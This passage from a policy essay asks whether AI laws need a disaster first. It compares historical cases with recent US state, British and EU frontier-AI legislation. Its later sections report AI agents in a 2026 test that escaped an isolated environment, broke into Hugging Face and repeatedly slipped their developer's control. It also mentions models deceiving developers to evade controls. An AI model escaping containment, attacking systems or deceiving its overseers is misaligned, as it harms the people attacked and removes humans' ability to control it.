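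The government's 1989 bill contained two versions of the clause on research, one banning it and one allowing it for up to 14 days. The government let MPs vote as they liked. In April 1990 they chose to allow research by 364 votes to 193, and the bill became law that November. The proposal came from a committee, the threat of a ban made the issue urgent, and the government made time for a debate. Education seems to have mattered too, since many more MPs supported research in 1990 than in 1985. However, the two votes were on different bills, and some of the change may have come from the election in between.

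The Climate Change Act 2008 took only three years to pass. Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign in May 2005 with help from the singer Thom Yorke, and members of three parties introduced a bill similar to the one it wanted. lgonza and a co-author report that around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The government announced its own climate bill 18 months into the campaign. By then David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, had endorsed the idea, partly to make his party look modern, and Labour did not want him to get the credit for it. An official review of the economics of climate change had also just argued that acting early would cost less than waiting. The Commons gave the bill final approval by 463 votes to 3.

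Party competition seems to have created the pressure to legislate that a disaster creates elsewhere. It helped that the UK's Climate Change Act put duties on the government and not directly on companies or drivers. Ministers had to meet five-year limits on emissions but could decide later how to meet them, so in 2008 few people could see what they would lose. While the bill was in Parliament, the government even raised the target for 2050 from a 60 per cent cut in emissions to 80 per cent. An AI law that obliged a government to measure and report risks might attract the same broad support, but a licensing law would make it clear from the start who would lose.

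The two laws passed without a disaster are British, while the three that followed disasters are American. A British prime minister with a majority can normally get a law passed, but a bill in Congress can fail in so many ways that it may take a shock to get it through. This difference could explain the pattern just as well as anything about the subjects of the laws.

Congress can act without a disaster, however. A bill against genetic discrimination, which would close the gap in disability law that Bennett Moses described, had been before Congress since 1995. It took 13 years to pass, even though the final votes in 2008 were 95 to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 1 in the House. Employers and insurers had objected for years, but few of them were using genetic tests, so they had little business to lose.

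### When a disaster changes nothing

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The shooting fit the definition of a focusing event about as well as any event could. The Senate had already passed wider background checks for gun shows in 1999, after the Columbine school shooting, but they never became law. After Sandy Hook, Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, who both had good ratings from the gun lobby, wrote a compromise that would have extended checks to gun shows and internet sales. Polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported checks on all buyers.

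On 17 April 2013 the amendment got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, supported it but voted against it so that he could call another vote later. The senators who blocked it had enough information and time, and a draft to vote on. Some had principled objections, and many came from states where opponents of gun control were more likely than its supporters to vote on that issue alone. Connecticut and New York tightened their gun laws within months, while some other states loosened theirs. Congress passed a narrower law in June 2022, a month after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas.

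Of these cases, the Sandy Hook shooting gives the most reason to doubt that an accident would settle the argument about AI. A disaster can make people care more about an issue without changing which side they are on. If the parties have taken opposite positions on AI before an accident, each may see it as proof that it was right.

### Scientists' own rules

The debate over recombinant DNA ended with neither a disaster nor a law. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined genes from different species, in case they created dangerous microbes. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health turned these into formal guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied only to research the agency funded,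 so companies could ignore them.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to everyone. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research. Biologists who had called for caution now lobbied against the bill, partly because new studies suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria could not start an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew his support in September 1977, and none of the bills passed. The agency later relaxed its guidelines several times.

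No epidemic followed, so leaving the matter to the guidelines looks like a good decision. The scientists' rules had also removed the best argument for a law, that nobody was addressing the risk. Voluntary safety policies at AI companies could weaken the case for a law in Congress in the same way, whether or not they are adequate. The biologists had advantages that AI developers lack. Most biologists depended on one public funder that could cut off their grants, and they could test in a laboratory whether a weakened microbe would survive in a human gut.

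### Which disasters change the agenda

Because these cases are famous, they are a poor basis for estimating how often disasters lead to laws. Suppose Congress passed 20 safety laws in some period, 15 of them after a disaster. Looking only at the laws would make disasters seem very effective, even if there were 300 disasters of similar size in that period and only 5 per cent were followed by a law. To know whether the disasters caused even those 15 laws, one would also need to know how often Congress passes such laws when there has been no recent disaster.

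People remember Elixir Sulfanilamide because of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. When the FDA's commissioner pressed for that act, he also listed deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol (a drug sold some years earlier), liver damage from cinchophen (a painkiller), and poisonings from medicines containing radium. None of these had got the bill passed. Similarly, because the 2008 bank rescue, the consumer finance bureau and the Patriot Act passed, people cite them as examples of disasters leading to laws.

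People can also find a disaster to explain almost any law after the fact. A heatwave killed tens of thousands of Europeans two years before the Big Ask began, and an American railway company was caught secretly testing its workers' genes in 2001. If events like these count as crises, no case could disprove the claim that laws need a crisis.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland avoided part of this problem by comparing what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides about the book, his model says that attention to a disaster depends on media coverage, the damage and deaths, how widely the effects are felt, how many groups mobilise to talk about it, and how participants feel about existing policy.

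The model works better for earthquakes than for hurricanes, although both are sudden and destructive. According to the slides, this is because there is more politics around earthquakes. Seismologists and engineers have long pressed for research and safer buildings, and Congress set up a federal programme for this in 1977. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates. The difference also appears in testimony to congressional committees. Witnesses on earthquakes talked mainly about the federal programme to reduce earthquake damage when they were not discussing a particular earthquake. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mostly about disaster relief, whether or not they had a particular storm in mind.

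When nobody works on prevention between disasters, legislators tend to pay for repairs and then turn to other issues. Even for earthquakes, witnesses who discussed a specific event mostly talked about relief. After an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, Congress might find it easier to compensate the hospitals than to regulate the AI's developer.

Birkland found that after a disaster, some organised groups try to expand the issue while others try to contain it. Kefauver, for example, turned thalidomide from a foreign medical story into an argument for his bill. A company that wants to contain an accident can blame a careless customer, announce its own reforms or promise an investigation. Frontier AI is more like oil or guns than earthquakes because it has well-funded groups on both sides. An AI incident will probably draw attention, but to a dispute that is already under way.

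His results concern what Congress discusses, and most of them are about natural disasters and industrial accidents from before the 1990s. They are good evidence that advocates affect what follows an event, but they do not show how likely a particular accident is to produce a statute.

### How AI harms compare

The cause of the elixir disaster was unusually clear. One company sold one product, and the American Medical Association's laboratory soon identified the poison. Someone who used an AI model to plan an attack might leave no sign of having used it, or might have succeeded without it. Fraud and job losses caused by AI are spread over millions of people, most of whom cannot tell what part a model played. The attack on Hugging Face was more like the elixir disaster, because the victim and the developer were both known.

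Thalidomide is a closer comparison for harms that are hard to trace. In Lenz's first questionnaire, about one in five mothers of affected babies reported taking the drug. When he asked about thalidomide by name, the figure rose to half. Much of the evidence was missing until someone suspected a cause and asked about it. A duty to report AI incidents could help, but a legislature would have to pass it before the event it is meant to explain.

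Some harms also cannot be undone. The FDA recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons of elixir, largely by sending nearly all its field staff to check sales records and knock on doors. The missing six gallons caused all the deaths. A similar recall is not possible after a developer has published a model's weights.

The pattern of disaster followed by law fails for the gravest risks, because it requires a disaster bad enough to frighten legislators but small enough to leave them in charge. A near miss or an accident in another country might be enough to prompt a law. The United States passed the 1962 drug amendments mostly because thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe. An FDA official had kept the drug off the American market, using a power Congress created in 1938 after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

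## What legislatures did before the incidents of summer 2026

Between 2023 and early July 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed laws on the most capable AI models without waiting for a disaster. AI did cause harm in those years, but none of it was as deadly as the elixir poisonings or as easy to trace to one company. Congress and the British Parliament passed no such laws.

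### More than a thousand bills a year

American state legislatures introduced 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 136 (12 per cent), according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 introduced and 131 enacted (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Their close agreement is reassuring because Hayden argues that state AI laws are mostly sensible, while CCIA wants Congress to override many of them.

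Only 26 of the 136 new laws directly regulated AI companies. Hayden also examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that just 33 had specific rules for AI developers or for organisations that use AI. Another 43 were budget laws that funded things such as degree programmes and wildfire forecasting. The largest group he describes in detail, 82 laws in 38 states, dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Deepfakes have victims who can testify at hearings, and few businesses lose money when a state bans them.

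Very few laws therefore covered frontier models, and Congress had enacted none of them. When California was debating its first frontier bill in 2024, the House science committee had recently approved nine bills, but KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that nothing similar in scope to California's bill had got out of any committee in Congress. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

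### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to shut their models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, among its supporters. Large technology companies, investors and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Wiener said he did not want to repeat a history of "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands".

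Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But he objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and the computing power used to train them, so it might miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. Fortune (2024) noted that he had just signed 17 narrower AI bills, on matters such as election deepfakes and the watermarking of AI content.

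Newsom's point about smaller models is a good one, but judging risk by where people use a model would miss a model that escapes its developer's control during testing, before any hospital or bank has used it. He also worried about driving away an industry important to California. Whatever weight he gave each reason, he said he accepted that the danger was real and still rejected the remedy, so the veto is evidence for conflict over values or interests rather than for ignorance.

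He then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders assess models. It also argued that policymakers can act on a risk before it has caused harm, giving the example that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode.

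Wiener wrote several of these recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law omits SB 1047's rules on shutting down models and its special liability for harm.

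No disaster occurred between the veto and the signature. The expert report is one of the clearest examples of advice being incorporated into a frontier AI law. But Newsom commissioned it after vetoing a stricter bill, and SB 53 required much less of developers than that bill did, so he might have signed the same text in 2024 without any report.

### New York and Illinois

Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that he found no evidence of states copying one another's AI laws up to 2022, though he expected it to happen later. States soon began copying one another's frontier AI laws, partly because legislators were sharing text.

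New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, on 12 June 2025. Gounardes (2025) compared the act to requiring seatbelts and airbags. The sponsors had no accident to point to, so they argued from a laboratory test. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cites OpenAI's finding that its latest model was close to being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat.

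New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, was stronger than California's SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She proposed replacing the whole text with SB 53, almost word for word. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the compromise that followed. It dropped the ban on unsafe releases, but it gave companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days and created a state office to oversee the law. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that the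 legislature rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026.

In February 2025, Illinois Representative Daniel Didech proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), a frontier AI bill with yearly outside audits. The following year he and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, both Democrats, got SB 315 through the legislature. According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), the House passed it unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

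All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), they define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms, as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or evades human control.

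| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
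| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* recounts that advocates had wanted audits in the two earlier laws but failed to get them. In an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI pointed out the opposite problem to Dougherty: the audit only checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year.

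The duty to report incidents also has a large gap. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, or causes harm on the scale of a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even without such harm, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company whose model broke into someone else's computers without hurting anyone might not have to report the break-in, although legislators would need to hear about such near misses to act before a disaster.

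The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' choice, arguing that regulation should start with mandatory transparency when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a sensible answer to the pacing problem, because a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't become obsolete when models improve. The focus on transparency also explains why companies could accept these laws. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE contained rules that might have stopped a release, and neither bill got past a governor in that form.

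### What took the place of a disaster

When Pritzker signed SB 315, Didech said the harms it addressed were not theoretical. He cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. These events may have won some votes, but Didech had introduced his first bill more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they do not explain why he began working on the subject. If they were the triggering crisis, it is also unclear why they did not produce a law in Congress.

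The conflict with Washington may have helped more. When New York's legislature passed RAISE, the US House had just voted to block state AI laws for ten years. Hochul signed the bill a week after President Trump ordered his administration to challenge such laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. She said she cared about protecting people from AI and the federal government didn't. Pritzker made a similar complaint about Congress and the president. For a Democratic governor, signing an AI law had become a way to oppose Trump, much as the British parties once competed to get credit for a climate law.

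Passing a law was also easier in California, New York and Illinois than in Congress. All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, and none of their senates has a rule like the one that lets 41 US senators block most bills. Democratic control doesn't fully explain the laws, because most Democratic states had no comparable law and nearly all Republicans in the Illinois legislature voted for SB 315.

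### Congress and the fight over state laws

The best-known AI law that Congress passed in this period was the Take It Down Act. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024. Victims campaigned for it, including Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. The Senate passed the bill without objection in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

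No single shocking event preceded the law, but members of Congress could meet the people it was meant to protect. Some civil liberties groups warned that people would misuse the removal rule to censor lawful material, but hardly any business wanted to defend the images. The law is therefore equally consistent with the idea that Congress needs a visible harm and the idea that it acts when nobody powerful stands to lose. A law on frontier models has no such visible harm behind it, and powerful interests stand to lose from it.

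Congress spent more effort on whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its 2025 budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A later attempt to pass preemption in Congress also failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on the subject, though an order cannot repeal a state law. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state rules.

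The pressure reached Republican states too. In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection at frontier developers. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, so opposing the White House on AI evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him, though other factors may have decided the contest.

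Colorado had passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. Governor Jared Polis disliked it, and the legislature postponed its start to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled and before the law had taken effect, Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notifying people.

In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft federal law on frontier AI, the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft required audits of the leading developers twice a year in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of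 state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Less than two weeks after the draft was published, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze.

Companies have a reasonable case for a single rule. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel that states could define AI products differently and that small firms might leave states where compliance costs too much. He cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do it. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumed. Schruers's argument is weaker for frontier models, because the three state laws are nearly the same and small firms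 don't train such models. The laws also let states accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, though Illinois requires any such standard to include audits.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections rather than remove them. Members who can write 269 pages on audits and preemption have basic knowledge of AI. They disagreed about who should make the rules and how strict those rules should be, and a briefing on extinction does not settle that disagreement.

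### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme for the parliamentary session, the new Labour government said it would seek suitable legislation but did not name a bill. Two years later it had not published any draft legislation.

Britain's delay is harder to explain than inaction in Congress, because the government had a large majority and its AI Security Institute could tell ministers what the newest models could do. But the government wanted American technology companies to invest in Britain, and it was in a long dispute with musicians and writers over the use of their work to train models. A bill would have forced it to make choices on both issues, while delay did it little harm as long as nothing went wrong. Parliament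 did make it a crime in 2025 to create sexual deepfakes of adults without consent. Like Congress, it acted on an AI harm with identifiable victims before acting on frontier risks.

### Eighteen and a half months

A law that passes without a disaster may still arrive late. RAISE passed the legislature on 12 June 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18.5 months later. One way to judge the delay is to ask how much AI models could improve in the meantime. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

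2^(*t*/*d*)

METR's original estimate of *d* was about seven months, and more recent estimates are closer to four.

| Delay | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days, had Hochul signed the first version of RAISE the day it passed | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 18.5 months, RAISE as it happened | about 25-fold | about 6-fold |
| 36 months, the proposed freeze on state laws | about 500-fold | about 35-fold |

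So if the best model could do one-hour tasks when the legislature voted, the best model when the law takes effect could do 6- to 25-hour tasks. Fiefia's remark to the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" looks fair on either assumption.

These figures measure capability, not harm, and a model that can work for six times as long is not six times as dangerous. The tasks are mostly in software, where AI has improved especially fast. Recent measurements are uncertain because the newest models complete most of the tasks in METR's collection, and the trend could slow or speed up before 2027.

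Legislators' ignorance explains little of the delay. The governor signed New York's RAISE Act about six months after it passed, and it will take effect about a year after that. The first version would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after she signed it, but the rewrite delayed the date by more than nine months, to January 2027. New York used part of the time to open a registration portal for developers, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. California allowed about three months between signature and start, so New York probably did not need a whole year.

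The negotiation also made the law more likely to become outdated. The National Law Review explained that the first version covered some cheaper models trained on a frontier model's output, a method called distillation. The final text has no such clause and relies on the threshold of 10^26 operations. As methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less computing power, so some capable models may fall outside the law. Newsom had pointed out this weakness in SB 1047, but he later signed SB 53 with a similar threshold. New York's new office can add reporting rules by itself, but only the legislature can change the threshold. From 2028, the office must report each year and recommend any changes to the law.

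### The European Union and a bill already under way

The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, again without a disaster to prompt it. The draft regulated AI systems according to their use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for others, such as choosing job applicants, and mostly left the rest alone. This made sense when companies built each system for a particular purpose, but the draft hardly dealt with models that have many uses, from writing job adverts and poems to writing computer viruses.

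The EU's draft AI Act was 19 months old when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A week later, the EU's member governments agreed their position on the draft, leaving most of the detail on general-purpose models for later. The European Parliament added duties for developers of these models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for a code of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, just after the US Senate finished its Insight Forums. The law requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group.

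ChatGPT seems to have made AI urgent for European legislators, as it did for American local officials. The Europeans could respond within months because they already had a bill to amend. That supports the case for preparing frameworks early, although the bill did not fit the technology that arrived, and its drafters had to add a new part.

The rest took much longer. The act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission got the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and 44 months after ChatGPT's release. But the EU has stronger tools than the American states. The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new act. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a dangerous model from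 the European market.

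## What governments did after the incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. Congress had only competing drafts to work from, whereas European legislators already had a bill they could amend when ChatGPT arrived. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), California's attorney general says the attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". Other companies, including Anthropic, disclosed similar breaches. No deaths or injuries have been reported.

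The attack is the first real test of the crisis claim for frontier AI. If Congress had only been waiting for a shock, the attack should have led it to do something it would not otherwise have done. By 4 December, four and a half months after the announcement, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The table lists the main American responses, from the weakest kind to the strongest.

| Kind | Date in 2026 | Response | Position on 4 December |
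| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement | 29 September | Senator Luján calls for a Senate select committee on AI | No agreement |
| Statement | October | Senator Cantwell publishes six principles for governing AI | No agreed bill |
| Statement | 19 November | Senator Hickenlooper asks for a "day-one plan" on AI | Schumer promises an agenda for January |
| Voluntary agreement | 29 September | Six company heads sign an accord with President Trump | Not legally binding |
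| Inquiry | September | California investigates OpenAI and serves a subpoena | Followed by a lawsuit |
| Lawsuit | 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Allegations untested |
| Bill | 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee |
| Bill | About the same time | FRONTIER Act | One sponsor is rewriting it |
| Unpublished draft | Reported 10 September | Bipartisan Senate safety bill | Talks stalled in September |
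| Bill | 23 September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No sign of progress |
| Federal law | None | None | None |

### An accord and a lawsuit

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord. Trump has encouraged the industry to regulate itself. AP reports that the accord left room for later regulation but relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. It therefore required less than the Illinois law, which makes outside audits compulsory.

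In the 1970s, scientists' own rules removed the best argument for a law on recombinant DNA. The companies' accord has not had that effect so far, since members of Congress kept drafting bills after it was signed. Supervision is also getting harder, which is one reason to doubt self-policing. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that it is increasingly difficult to understand why the models do what they do.

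California went further, using existing law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month and sued in November. His suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers harms such as polluted water and blocked roads. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

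Bonta described the attack as the result of a company's carelessness, which judges know how to deal with. In *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), likewise says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Sanders took nearly the opposite lesson from the same events, that nobody can safely build the most advanced systems. Baumgartner and Jones would expect the two descriptions to lead to different policies, and they have.

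The case also suggests how little an outside investigator can learn. Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with published material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The US Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and the Australian parliament also had inquiries, and more will probably follow. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what members of Congress have promised to investigate. Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas in both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

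### Four bills

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

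The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured tests. The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. New York's law has a similar gap. Lieu and Moran seem to have had a different kind of incident in mind. They had probably started writing the bill before the announcement, since two days is very little time to write one.

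Representatives Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) from the draft they had published in June. They must have introduced it at about the same time as Lieu's H.R. 9917, since the bill numbers are only eight apart. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, which make up most of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

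In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill stronger than any of those state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms, which Reuters had obtained from aides and a lobbyist. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The federal law would override state AI laws.

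The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify models. Cruz described the talks as being about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, although a cyberattack had made the subject urgent. He had also cancelled a committee markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. When the talks stalled at the end of September, the senators had not published a text.

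Sanders and Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the act would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Work on advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

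Sanders's bill would permanently ban AI "superintelligence" and give the department a seat in the Cabinet, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

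A crime punishable by prison needs a clear definition, and the bill's definitions are hard to apply. Nobody could safely test whether a system is capable of destroying humanity. The precursor characteristics may be too broad, because researchers have already caught existing models deceiving people. Depending on the final wording, the ban could cover products that millions of people use. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, and its head called for "a more measured approach". Casar said some critics also objected to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Under the bill, the new department would help negotiate such an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

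The ban has almost no chance of becoming law under Trump. It could still affect other bills by making them look moderate, or by keeping the subject on the agenda, as Enoch Powell's proposed ban did for embryo research in Britain.

### What the attack caused

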